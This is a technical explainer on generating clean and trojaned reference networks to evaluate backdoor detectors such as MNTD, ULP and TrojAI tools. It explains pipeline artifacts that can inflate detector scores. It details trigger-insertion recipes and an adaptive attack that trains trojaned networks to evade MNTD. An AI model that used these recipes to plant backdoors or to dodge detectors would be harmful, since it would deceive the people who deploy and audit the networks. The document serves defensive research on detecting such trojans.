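# Building populations of clean and trojaned reference models for detector evaluation

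## What a reference population is and how it can mislead

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour trained into a neural network that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a coloured patch, an image filter or a phrase, is present in the input. Without the trigger, the network works normally, so tests on ordinary data show nothing wrong. Since about 2019, researchers have been building detectors that take a trained network and output a probability that it contains a trojan. To train and test these detectors, they generate a reference population of hundreds or thousands of networks, some clean and some trojaned. They know which networks are trojaned because they made them all themselves.

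A high score on such a population is usually the main evidence that a detector works. It is good evidence only if the trojan is the only difference between the trojaned and clean networks that a detector could pick up. This is hard to arrange, so a detector with a high score may have found some trace of how the trojaned networks were made instead of the trojan itself.

### The stop sign with a yellow square

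The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They started with a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the doctored copies. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

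Two measurements describe such a network. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants, which is 90.3% here. An attacker wants both to be high. The owner can measure only clean accuracy, because measuring ASR requires knowing the trigger.

A trigger also has to be rare in normal use, or the owner will find it by accident, but it need not be artificial. The *TrojAI* page of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes the agency's detection programme and gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) uses the yellow square to introduce the public detector competition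 that came out of the same programme.

### Networks as data points

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes dataset-level detection, which examines the training data for poisoned examples, from input-level detection, which checks whether a particular input is triggering a trojan, and model-level detection, which judges whether the network itself is trojaned. Someone who downloads a finished network has no access to its training data and may want an answer before using it, so they need a model-level detector. Reference populations exist mainly for this kind of detector.

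A model-level detector, like an image classifier, needs more than a handful of examples for training and testing, but each of its examples is a whole network. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, define the task as learning a function $\phi:\mathcal{F}\to\{0,1\}$ from a set of trained networks to the labels clean and trojaned, so each additional data point requires another training run.

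Testing a detector takes a fair number of reference networks. If a detector catches 90% of trojaned networks in the long run, its measured rate on a test with 10 trojaned networks has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. With 200, the standard error falls to about 2. Training a detector takes even more networks. Even a small image network can have 90,000 weights, and in a space with far more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can split 400 networks into almost any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. A perfect score on the networks used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the detector works, and it has to be tested on new ones. *Odyssey* (2020), which introduced one of the early collections, called the lack of a large benchmark set of clean and trojaned networks a major bottleneck for the field.

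How much a detector asks of the population depends on how it works.

Weight analysis examines a network's parameters without running it on any input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual method, which is to compute statistics of each layer's weights, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and norms, and train an off-the-shelf classifier, such as a random forest, on them. This requires many labelled clean and trojaned networks, preferably with the same architecture and task as the suspect, because trojans show up differently in different architectures. Some methods rely less on labelled networks. A team at the University of California San Diego found that a trojan that sends inputs of every class to one target class tends to concentrate positive weight in the target's row of the final layer.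 Their detector adds up each row and runs an outlier test on the sums, and labelled networks help only to set its threshold.

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that behaves like a trigger. In Neural Cleanse, as Kolouri and colleagues describe it, the search looks for the smallest patch that moves pictures from a source class to a target class. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so the search is slow, and it needs clean pictures to paste the patches on. Clean networks also have weak spots, called natural trojans if they work like a trigger, so deciding how small a patch is suspicious requires a reference population of known clean networks to measure how small their patches get. Inversion produces a candidate trigger that anyone can check on fresh pictures, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. Many inversion systems still end in a trained classifier. TopoTrigger, from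 the TrojAI programme, feeds a neural network the shape and colour of the recovered patches and how well they flip labels. Reese and colleagues report that its accuracy grew by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

A meta-classifier is a detector that is itself trained on labelled clean and trojaned networks. The general scheme in Xu and colleagues trains networks $f_1,\dots,f_m$ with known labels $b_1,\dots,b_m$, turns each network into a list of features $F(f_i)$, and fits an ordinary classifier to the pairs $(F(f_i), b_i)$. The features can be the network's outputs on chosen inputs or its weights, so the random forest on weight statistics is both a meta-classifier and a form of weight analysis. Meta-classifiers place the heaviest demands on the reference population, because they need many networks with each label and enough variety in triggers and training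 methods that the suspect network resembles something in the set. They also have no built-in definition of a trojan, so they can use any feature that separates the clean networks from the trojaned ones.

### How researchers generate the networks

Projects differ in detail, but the process runs roughly like this:

1. Draw the ingredients. Every network gets an architecture (the arrangement of its layers), task data, and a random seed that fixes chance choices such as the order of the training examples. A trojaned network also gets a trigger, a target behaviour and an insertion recipe. The recipe is everything that fixes how the trojan goes in: starting weights, share of poisoned data, learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), number of epochs (passes through the data) and stopping rule.
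2. Train. Some networks start from random weights, others from a published network that the builder then fine-tunes. The choice matters for detection. As Reese and colleagues explain, fine-tuning many copies of one source network leaves them all close to it, and a weight-analysis detector can then subtract the source and inspect what remains. Networks trained from scratch end up far apart and offer no such shortcut.
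3. Measure clean accuracy and ASR. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, add a third figure, the accuracy on clean examples of the classes that the trigger attacks. A network that misreads stop signs with or without the yellow square would have a fine ASR and would fail there.
4. Accept or reject. Kolouri and colleagues required an ASR above 90% and made sure that clean and trojaned networks performed similarly on clean data.
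5. Label. The builder records $y=1$ for a trojaned network and $y=0$ for a clean one. The label rests on what went into the training, together with the checks in the previous two steps.
6. Split. Detector developers get one part of the population to work with, and the rest serves for testing.

TrojAI produced 19,264 networks for its rounds and had another 28,235 left over, which either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus from bulk trojan insertion. The criteria were needed because a badly trained network that keeps misclassifying one category is hard to tell from a trojaned one. Reese and colleagues list error rate and overall accuracy among the significant confounders in trojan detection. But an acceptance rule can also introduce a difference between clean and trojaned networks. If trojaned networks must pass an ASR test and clean ones need not, the test will filter out recipes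 that insert trojans weakly, and the remaining trojaned networks will tend to come from long training or heavy poisoning.

### Pipeline artifacts

Ideally the label $y$ would be the only systematic difference between the two groups. Let $w$ be a network's weights, and let $z$ be a making-variable: something about its production that could have been the same for clean and trojaned networks, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps or the version of the training software. Then $z$ is a pipeline artifact if two conditions hold:

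- it is correlated with the label, $P(z\mid y=1)\neq P(z\mid y=0)$;
- it leaves a trace in the weights, meaning that among networks with the same label the distribution of $w$ still depends on $z$.

Both conditions have to hold. A variable that affects the weights but is spread evenly over the two groups adds noise without helping to distinguish them, and a detector that has only the finished network can't use a variable that leaves no trace there, even if it differs between the groups. The "same label" clause is needed because the trojan itself leaves a trace, so any variable correlated with the label would otherwise appear to leave one too. Because weights determine outputs, a detector that only sends the network inputs and examines its outputs can also exploit an artifact in the weights.

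Artifacts can arise even in careful work, and *BadNets* describes two training choices that could produce them. Gu and colleagues added their doctored pictures to the training set without removing the originals. If they add 10% as many doctored pictures as originals, a trojaned network sees 10% more pictures in every epoch than a clean one, and at the same batch size (the number of examples per training step) it takes 10% more steps. They also mention that some attacks on their handwritten-digit network would not converge until they changed the step size and the batch size. These differences didn't matter for showing that the attack works. But in a population of a thousand networks built the same way, with the clean half left on default settings, step count, step size and batch size would all be correlated with the clean or trojaned label.

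There is direct evidence that many such differences leave marks in the weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small, trojan-free image networks with randomly drawn settings, then trained meta-classifiers to predict the settings from the weights. On networks of one fixed architecture, with 92,868 weights each, they could tell with fairly high accuracy which dataset, optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), activation function and weight initialisation had been used. They predicted batch size less accurately. A deep meta-classifier did best, but for dataset, optimiser and activation function, a linear classifier on simple statistics of each layer was not far behind, and weight-analysis detectors use much the same statistics. The information is also spread widely through the weights, since a run of 5,000 consecutive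 weights, about 5% of a typical network, was enough to predict many settings well.

*MLDS* (2021) did something similar for training data alone. With five data sources and 1,000 networks trained on each, a small neural network identified the source from a network's flattened weights with 99% to 100% accuracy. With a hundred sources, accuracy was 46%, compared with 1% for guessing.

These were mostly coarse differences in small networks. Telling one optimiser from another is presumably easier than telling ten epochs from twelve, so the results do not show that every small discrepancy in a recipe leaves a usable trace in the trained network. Experience from TrojAI suggests that fine settings matter too, because Reese and colleagues found many detectors extremely sensitive to changes in learning rate and number of epochs.

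### A detector that reads only the recipe

The usual score for a detector is ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen trojaned network above a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The score depends only on the ranking, so a detector can get 1.0 even if every probability it outputs is too high.

Take a population of 200 clean and 200 trojaned networks made by two recipes. Recipe B might use a lower learning rate and more epochs than recipe A; a clean network can go through either one, minus the poison. The builder found that trojans take better under B and used it for most of the trojaned networks:

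| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 180 | 20 |
| Trojaned | 20 | 180 |

Suppose a detector responds only to the recipe, outputting 1 for recipe B and 0 for recipe A. It flags 180 of the 200 trojaned networks, a true-positive rate of 0.9, and 20 of the 200 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 0.1. ROC-AUC is the fraction of the 40,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network in which the trojaned network scores higher, with ties counting half. The trojaned network scores higher in 180 × 180 = 32,400 pairs, the clean one scores higher in 20 × 20 = 400, and the remaining 7,200 are ties. The ROC-AUC is therefore (32,400 + 3,600) / 40,000 = 0.9.

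That would pass for a good detector, and it has no information about trojans at all. Put it on a population where each group has 100 networks from each recipe. It flags half of the trojaned networks and half of the clean ones, and its ROC-AUC is 0.5. If $p_1$ is the share of trojaned networks made by recipe B and $p_0$ the share of clean ones, the general result is

$$\text{ROC-AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_1-p_0).$$

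With a milder imbalance of 60% to 40%, the detector still scores 0.6. A detector that identifies each recipe correctly only 90% of the time still scores 0.82 on the original population.

The usual safeguard of testing on held-back networks does not help here, because a random split of the 400 leaves about the same 90-to-10 imbalance in both halves and the score stays near 0.9. Computing ROC-AUC separately within each recipe does expose the problem. The detector gives all 200 networks made by B the same score, so its ROC-AUC on them is 0.5, and the same is true for A. A detector that found nine in ten trojans and raised a false alarm on one in ten clean networks, whatever the recipe, would score 0.9 both on the full population and within each recipe. But this check requires a record of which recipe made each network, and a builder who didn't think the recipe mattered may not have kept one.

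Builders have four main ways to prevent the problem or limit it:

- Balancing uses every recipe equally often for clean and trojaned networks, which makes $p_1-p_0$ zero for every variable the builder thought to balance.
- A matched clean model is a clean network put through the same steps as a trojaned one, with harmless data in place of the poisoned data; in the *BadNets* case that could mean extra copies of stop signs without the square and with correct labels.
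- Held-out recipes appear only in the test networks, so a detector cannot profit from having learned which training recipes usually went with a trojan.
- A sequestered test set stays with the organiser, who runs submitted detectors on it out of their authors' sight; this stops people from tuning to the test networks, but an artifact that the training and test networks share gets through.

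## MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns, two detectors trained on generated networks

Two teams published meta-classifiers within a few months of each other in 2019, and each generated its own networks for training and testing. Xu and colleagues called their detector Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), and Kolouri and colleagues called theirs Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP). Both methods feed a few artificial inputs to the suspect network and pass its outputs to a small classifier, and both learn the inputs and the classifier together from labelled clean and trojaned networks. Both teams reported ROC-AUCs near 1.0 on several tasks, including on triggers that none of the training networks contained. Memorising the training triggers could not explain that result, but learning to recognise a recipe shared by all the trojaned networks could.

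### Jumbo learning

The defender in MNTD can send inputs to a finished network and record the probabilities it returns, but cannot see its weights or training data. The defender also has some clean data for the same task. Xu and colleagues simulated this by giving half of each training set to an attacker and 2% to the defender. For CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the defender's share is 1,000 pictures. The defender uses this data to train "shadow" networks, which stand in for networks like the suspect. The clean shadow networks were poor classifiers, averaging 39% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean networks.

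The defender doesn't know what kind of trojan to expect, so Xu and colleagues draw the trojan of each shadow network at random from a broad distribution. They call this jumbo learning. For images it goes as follows:

1. Draw a mask $\mathbf m$, an array of zeros and ones that marks where the trigger goes. With probability 20% it covers the whole picture. Otherwise it is a square of 2×2 to 5×5 pixels at a random position.
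2. Draw a pattern $\mathbf t$, with every pixel value uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a transparency $\alpha$. A whole-picture trigger gets a value between 0.8 and 0.95, so it is faint. A small one is opaque ($\alpha=0$) a quarter of the time and otherwise gets a value between 0.5 and 0.8.
4. Draw a target label $y_t$ uniformly from the classes, and a poisoned share $p$ uniformly between 0.05 and 0.5.
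5. Pick $pn$ of the $n$ clean examples, make a triggered copy of each with the label $y_t$, and add the copies to the $n$ originals.
6. Train a network on the enlarged set.

The triggered copy of an input $\mathbf x$ is

$$\mathbf x'=(1-\mathbf m)\cdot\mathbf x+\mathbf m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbf t+\alpha\,\mathbf x\big),$$

where the products run pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the picture stays as it was, and inside it the trigger and the picture mix. If a pixel has value 0.2, the trigger has 1.0 there and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the new value is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, a barely visible change. With $\alpha=0$ the pixel would become 1.0.

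The formula also applies to other data. The mask marks a stretch of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds in one-second recordings of spoken commands, and one to five hours in household electricity readings. For film reviews, Xu and colleagues insert a random phrase of one or two words.

The defender trains 2,048 trojaned shadow networks in this way and 2,048 clean ones on the unmodified data. Each network takes about 12 seconds to train on the MNIST handwritten digits, so the whole set takes about 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a suspect network then takes 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse on the same task.

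### Ten queries and a classifier

MNTD represents a network $f_i$ by its outputs on ten query inputs, concatenated into one vector $\mathcal R_i(X)=[f_i(\mathbf x_1)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,f_i(\mathbf x_{10})]$. With ten classes, this vector has 100 entries. A two-layer neural network, META, maps it to a score.

Random queries carry limited information, because a trojaned network behaves like a clean one on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore tune the queries $X$ along with META's parameters $\theta$:

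$$\min_{X,\theta}\ \sum_{i} L\big(\text{META}(\mathcal R_i(X);\theta),\,b_i\big),$$

where $b_i$ is the label of network $i$ and $L$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. The queries start as random noise. At each step the prediction error propagates back through META and then through the shadow network to the pixels of the queries, and both the pixels and $\theta$ shift to reduce it. This requires the weights of the shadow networks, which the defender has, but never those of the suspect. Without tuning, ROC-AUC dropped by as much as 0.3 in the worst case.

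On MNIST the tuned queries contained mostly small local patterns. Xu and colleagues speculate that this is because most trojaned shadow networks have small local triggers. If so, MNTD at least partly measures how a network responds to patches, as a trojan detector should.

A one-class variant does without trojaned shadow networks and learns only what clean ones have in common. It solves

$$\min_{X,\theta,\rho}\ \tfrac12\,\ell_2(\theta)+\frac{1}{\nu m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\ \rho-\text{META}(\mathcal R_i(X);\theta)\big)-\rho,$$

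with $m$ now the number of clean networks. The last term rewards a high threshold $\rho$, and the middle term penalises every clean network whose score falls short of it, with $\nu$ setting how heavily. The first term keeps META's parameters small. A suspect that scores low is unlike the clean networks, and the detector flags it.

For the test, Xu and colleagues trained 256 clean networks on the attacker's data for each task, plus 256 trojaned with opaque patches and 256 with faint whole-input triggers (patches only for the film reviews). The ROC-AUCs were:

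| Task | Jumbo, patch | Jumbo, whole input | One-class, patch | One-class, whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 or less |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Electricity readings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | – | 0.50 or less | – |

The jumbo version averages 0.97. The one-class version is near perfect on electricity readings but no better than guessing on film reviews, and Xu and colleagues leave the reason to future work. In principle, the one-class version should appeal to anyone worried about pipeline artifacts, because without trojaned examples it can't learn how the two groups' recipes differ. But it flags any departure from the clean shadow networks, including an unusual training schedule. In this experiment every suspect, clean or trojaned, had trained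 on 25 times as much data as the shadow networks.

### How Universal Litmus Patterns work

ULP's artificial inputs are images that Kolouri and colleagues call litmus patterns. A patent on the method, HRL Laboratories' *System and method for detecting backdoor attacks in convolutional neural networks*, sets out the training loop. It starts with $M$ random images and a random classifier. It feeds the images to a training network, joins the outputs into one vector and has the classifier predict whether the network is trojaned. The error then propagates back to update both the classifier and the images, and the loop repeats until they settle. Formally, with training networks $f_n$ and labels $c_n$, the patterns $z_m$ and the classifier $h$ minimise

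$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(h(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)),\,c_n\big)+\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}R(z_m).$$

The regulariser $R$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the patterns smooth. The classifier is linear, so it is simpler than META. Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random units in the training networks during this process, hoping the patterns would work with a variety of architectures.

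They made 20 triggers of 5×5 pixels and trained close to 2,000 networks for each of two image sets and about 1,000 for CIFAR10, half of them trojaned in each case:

| Image set | Architecture | Networks for training | Networks for testing | ROC-AUC, 10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | similar to VGG | about 900 | about 900 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10 | similar to VGG | 800 | 200 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | similar to VGG, with a module that realigns the picture | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.90 |

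VGG is a family of image networks with many layers of small filters. Each trojan maps one source class to one target class. For MNIST, the team trained ten trojaned networks for each of the 90 possible pairs. The published code adds a fourth population of modified ResNets (networks in which some connections skip layers) trained on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Kolouri and colleagues recommend using 2,000 of these networks for training and 200 for testing.

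Training and test networks share no triggers in the MNIST, traffic-sign, CIFAR10 and Tiny-ImageNet populations. In the CIFAR10 and Tiny-ImageNet populations, ten of the 20 triggers go only into training networks and the other ten only into test networks. The traffic-sign test networks also have new source-target pairs.

Xu and colleagues had a weaker separation in their main test. They made sure that no shadow network repeated a trojan setting from the attacker's networks, but random pixel values would hardly ever produce an exact repeat anyway. The two sets of triggers still come from much the same distribution, so the additional tests provide better evidence on unfamiliar triggers.

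On CIFAR10, one pattern scored only 0.68, but five scored 0.99. For comparison, a trigger-inversion search modelled on Neural Cleanse scored 0.94 on MNIST, 0.59 on CIFAR10 and 0.74 on traffic signs.

On CIFAR10, the detector with five patterns classified only 74.5% of the test networks correctly, despite a ROC-AUC of 0.99. This can happen if the detector ranked the test networks almost perfectly but the cut-off learned on the training networks was wrong for them. The 74.5% is more relevant to someone with a single suspect network, who has no ranking to consult.

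### What the held-out tests cover

ULP's ROC-AUC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR10 when the test networks had ten triggers not used in training, so it had not simply memorised its ten training triggers. A meta-classifier that had would be guessing on these networks, and its ROC-AUC would be 0.5. The split is still a narrow test of unfamiliar triggers, because all 20 are 5×5 patches and on two of the three image sets all of them are in a corner. Kolouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how different the test triggers could be before detection fails.

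Xu and colleagues went further. They kept the jumbo-trained detector and confronted it with trojans outside its distribution, then ran separate experiments in which the shadow networks had the wrong architecture or the wrong data:

| Missing from the shadow networks | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Larger trigger shapes (apple, heart, diagonal, corners, watermark), MNIST | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| The same shapes, CIFAR10 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
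| All-to-all trojans, which move every class to the next one | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Parameter attack, which retrains a finished network to respond to a computed trigger | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Latent attack, whose trojan becomes active only after the victim fine-tunes the network | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| The suspect's architecture | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| The suspect's source of data | 0.83 to 1.00 |

The architecture test used six well-known image architectures, trained to tell dogs from cats. Each in turn served as the suspect architecture, and the shadow networks came from the other five, with 64 of each. There were only 16 clean and 16 trojaned suspects per architecture, so a ROC-AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of around 0.07. The detector clearly beat guessing, but there were too few suspects to show which architectures are harder.

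These wide-ranging tests make it hard to argue that MNTD merely recognises a few trigger shapes. However, the table does not include the insertion recipe, and neither team held out a learning rate, a number of epochs or a stopping rule. A trigger split leaves the same recipes in both the training and test sets, so a detector that responds only to the recipe would pass it as easily as a random split.

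MNTD detected some unfamiliar trojans better than familiar ones. On CIFAR10 it scored 0.92 on ordinary patches but 0.99 on both all-to-all trojans and the parameter attack. All-to-all trojans may be easier to detect because they affect all ten classes. The parameter attack trains the trojaned network for an extra round, and Xu and colleagues report no such round for the clean networks. For the latent attack they fine-tuned both groups, and the CIFAR10 score was 0.93. The parameter and latent attacks also differ in other ways, including trigger size, so the difference in scores is at most a hint that the extra training helped the detector.

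In a related test, Kolouri and colleagues replaced the optimised patterns with random noise and trained only the classifier. A single noise image separated clean from trojaned MNIST networks with a ROC-AUC of 0.94, as good as a single optimised pattern. On CIFAR10 and traffic signs, the ROC-AUC with noise was only 0.54 to 0.68. Kolouri and colleagues think ULP works because each pattern becomes a collage of many triggers, which produces a strong response in a trojaned network. A noise image isn't a collage of triggers, so the trojaned MNIST networks must differ from the clean ones in some more diffuse way.

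The poisoned data may explain this result. By default, there was one poisoned image for every two clean ones, and every poisoned image carried the target label, so the target class was over-represented in training. A network might then favour that class on meaningless input, even if the poisoned images had no trigger. When the team lowered the ratio in steps to 1%, detection with five noise images fell to almost 60%, while detection with five optimised patterns stayed above 95%. This favours ULP, because detection with the optimised patterns evidently depended on more than the imbalance. The poisoning ratio is the only part of the insertion recipe that either team varied systematically to test whether detection still worked.

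An attack on MNTD shows more directly that a trojan can work without the output pattern MNTD detects. Xu and colleagues considered an attacker who has the trained meta-classifier and adds its score to the trojaned network's training loss. The resulting networks always evaded MNTD, with negligible loss of clean accuracy or attack success. As a defence, they gave the meta-classifier random parameters that the attacker doesn't know and tuned only the queries, which brought the average ROC-AUC under attack to 0.89.

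### Training schedules

Xu and colleagues come closer than Kolouri and colleagues to matching their clean and trojaned networks. They trained all networks with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, and state that the attacker's clean networks had the same setting as the trojaned ones apart from their starting weights. They do not report the number of epochs or a stopping rule.

Even with identical training settings, a trojaned shadow network would take 5% to 50% more steps per epoch than a clean one, and 27.5% more on average. This is because the triggered copies are added to the full clean set, as in *BadNets*.

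Kolouri and colleagues give less detail about training for ULP. They report that the clean and trojaned groups match on clean accuracy, but give no learning rate, number of epochs or stopping rule for either group. Their code's instructions use a separate script for each group and include no training schedule. Similar accuracy does not imply similar training, because two networks can reach 99% on MNIST after very different numbers of epochs.

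So in MNTD's population the amount of training is probably correlated with the label. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) provides evidence that the detector can use this difference, which would make it a pipeline artifact. In experiments with MNTD's own code and architecture, the meta-classifier gave lower scores to trojaned networks trained on fewer examples, and ROC-AUC fell. The paper also reports a test on 40 VGG networks, half of them trojaned, trained on CIFAR10 until they stopped improving. Shadow networks usually get much less training than that. The meta-classifier gave high scores to both the clean and the trojaned VGG networks. This test changed the architecture as well as the amount of training, so it can't isolate the cause. But the paper also found that a slight change in the number of epochs was enough to make detection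 fail, and that the meta-classifier seemed to give higher scores to well-trained networks in general. Meta-classifiers for language models later had similar trouble when the strength of trojan training changed.

None of this shows how much of MNTD's 0.97 came from the extra training. A larger poisoned share also makes for a stronger trojan, and a detector of real trojans would respond to that as well. A matched clean population could tell the explanations apart. For each clean shadow network the builder would duplicate a random 5% to 50% of the examples, leave their labels correct and train as before. At 12 seconds each, 2,048 such networks for MNIST take about seven hours. The attacker's clean networks would need the same treatment, since the imbalance also helps a detector at test time. If ROC-AUC stayed near 1.0, the extra steps would not be the explanation. (Extra examples of the target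 class, as in the noise-image result, would need a separate control.)

Other groups have had less success with both detectors on their own networks. *UMD* (2023), which introduced a competing detector, reports that meta-classifiers trained with Xu and colleagues' released code performed poorly even on trojans that send every class to one target, the kind the shadow networks contained. *UMD* attributes this to poor transfer between the shadow networks' architecture and that of the suspect networks. The dogs-and-cats experiment had suggested better transfer, but its shadow networks covered five architectures.

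*Odyssey* reports a similar gap. MNTD classified 92.5% of the Odyssey collection's CIFAR10 networks correctly after training on other networks from the collection, and 64.2% in its original black-box mode. ULP classified 68.6% of the same networks correctly, a result *Odyssey* attributes to the mixture of four architectures. On the Tiny-ImageNet networks made by Kolouri and colleagues, MNTD scored 53.4%, close to chance, and ULP scored 96.5%.

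## The TrojAI software framework and the Odyssey collection

The MNTD and ULP networks were built to train and test those two detectors, but in 2020 two groups released material for use with any detector. Karra and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory released the TrojAI software framework, a set of Python tools for making trojaned networks in bulk. A team led from the University of Central Florida released *Odyssey*, a collection of 3,460 finished networks. Users of the framework can decide how closely the clean networks match the trojaned ones, while users of a finished collection have to accept its makers' choice.

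### How the framework makes a network

The first module, datagen, makes the pictures or texts. Its building blocks are entities (a digit, a sticker, a sentence), transforms that alter an entity (a rotation, an Instagram filter), and merges that insert one entity into another at a fixed or random place. A pipeline runs these steps in order. For example, a pipeline can poison a handwritten digit by drawing a small upside-down lambda, rotating it and pasting it onto the digit.

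An experiment definition then lists the pictures for the network in three tables: one for training, one for testing on clean pictures and one for testing on triggered ones. Each row gives a file, its true label, the label used in training and whether the trigger is present. In the TrojAI documentation, the default share of triggered data is 20%.

The second module, modelgen, takes the tables, an architecture and an optimiser, and trains as many networks as the user asks for, on one machine or a cluster. It also saves each network's training statistics and accuracy.

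These tables make it easy to build a matched clean model. If the user sets the training label back to the true label in every triggered row and trains again, the new network is trained on the same pictures in the same numbers, but without the wrong labels that would teach it the trojan.

The framework also covers game-playing agents. Karra and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Boxing, with a trigger that added 100 to every number the agent observed (wrapping around at 256). They reversed the sign of the reward in triggered training games. The trained agent averaged a reward of 52 in ordinary games and −63 in triggered ones.

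### Which trojans took hold

To find out what makes a trojan succeed, Karra and colleagues trained 2,160 networks on the MNIST digits. Every trojan was meant to make the network read a triggered 4 as a 5. They varied the poisoned share (six values from 5% to 50%), the trigger (the lambda or a random pattern in a rectangle), its placement (fixed or moving), its rotation and the batch size. They trained 15 networks for each of the 144 combinations. A network counted as a success if it reached 95% accuracy on both clean and triggered data.

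Adding up their results over batch sizes and rotations gives the number of successes out of 90:

| Poisoned share | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda, fixed place | 90 | 89 | 89 | 88 | 80 |
| Lambda, moving | 84 | 75 | 49 | 38 | 11 |
| Random rectangle, moving | 90 | 84 | 80 | 68 | 46 |

A trigger in a fixed place nearly always worked. When the trigger's position varied, more poisoned data made success less likely, contrary to what one might expect. Karra and colleagues give no reason. Perhaps a small mark that can appear anywhere is hard to distinguish from the strokes of the digit, so a network trained on many marked 4s labeled 5 also misclassifies ordinary 4s.

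Batch size made no clear difference to success, although the paper's abstract lists it as a factor. Training stopped when performance on clean data no longer improved, which took an average of 14.1 epochs with batches of 16 and 17.9 epochs with batches of 64. Smaller batches mean more steps per epoch, so the networks trained with batches of 16 still took about three times as many steps in total.

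The success rule also changes the mix of networks that remain. At a 5% poisoned share, 90 of the 174 remaining lambda networks have a fixed trigger. At 40%, 80 of 91 do. Anyone who used these networks to study how the poisoned share affects detection would partly be comparing moving triggers with fixed ones.

Karra and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method, on the successful networks. It flagged about 18% of them, with a somewhat higher rate for fixed triggers (19.6%) than for moving lambdas (14.1%). The smallest poisoned share in the study was 5%, so there were no clean networks on which to measure a false-positive rate. This makes the 18% hard to interpret, because Neural Cleanse would be no better than chance if it also flagged 18% of clean networks, but its rare flags would be trustworthy if it flagged none.

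### Two populations of digit networks

Other groups used the framework to make populations that did include clean networks. In *Cassandra*, Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) made 900 MNIST networks to test a new detector. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) made 810 networks with the same three small architectures.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Sikka and colleagues |
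|---|---|---|
| Clean and trojaned networks | 300 and 600 | 405 and 405 |
| Architectures | 100 clean and 200 trojaned of each | random for trojaned networks, counts not given |
| Triggered share of training data | 10%, 15% or 20% | 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% |
| Test for keeping a trojaned network | none reported | at least 90% on triggered data |
| Mean clean accuracy, clean networks | 98.7% to 99.1%, by architecture | 98.6% |
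| Mean clean accuracy, trojaned networks | 96.5% to 99.0%, by architecture and trojan | 97.4% |

A detector with access to a network can read its architecture directly, so it could exploit any correlation between architecture and whether the network is trojaned. The population of Zhang and colleagues has no such correlation, because two thirds of the networks of every architecture are trojaned.

Sikka and colleagues chose the architecture of each trojaned network at random and then discarded the networks below 90%, which could have left fewer networks of an architecture that is harder to trojan. The effect was probably small. For example, if the clean group had 135 networks of each architecture and the trojaned group had 105 of one and 150 of each of the others, a detector based only on whether a network had the rarer architecture would get a ROC-AUC of 0.54.

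Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sikka and colleagues matched the training data between clean and trojaned networks. Zhang and colleagues trained their clean networks only on ordinary digits, and Sikka and colleagues describe their clean networks as differing in random seed, with no harmless substitute for the poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues used 60,000 training pictures for both clean and trojaned networks, so their trojaned networks, unlike those in *BadNets* and MNTD, took no extra steps per epoch. But only the trojaned networks were trained on patched pictures and wrong labels. A detector could learn to recognise either of these differences without finding a working trigger.

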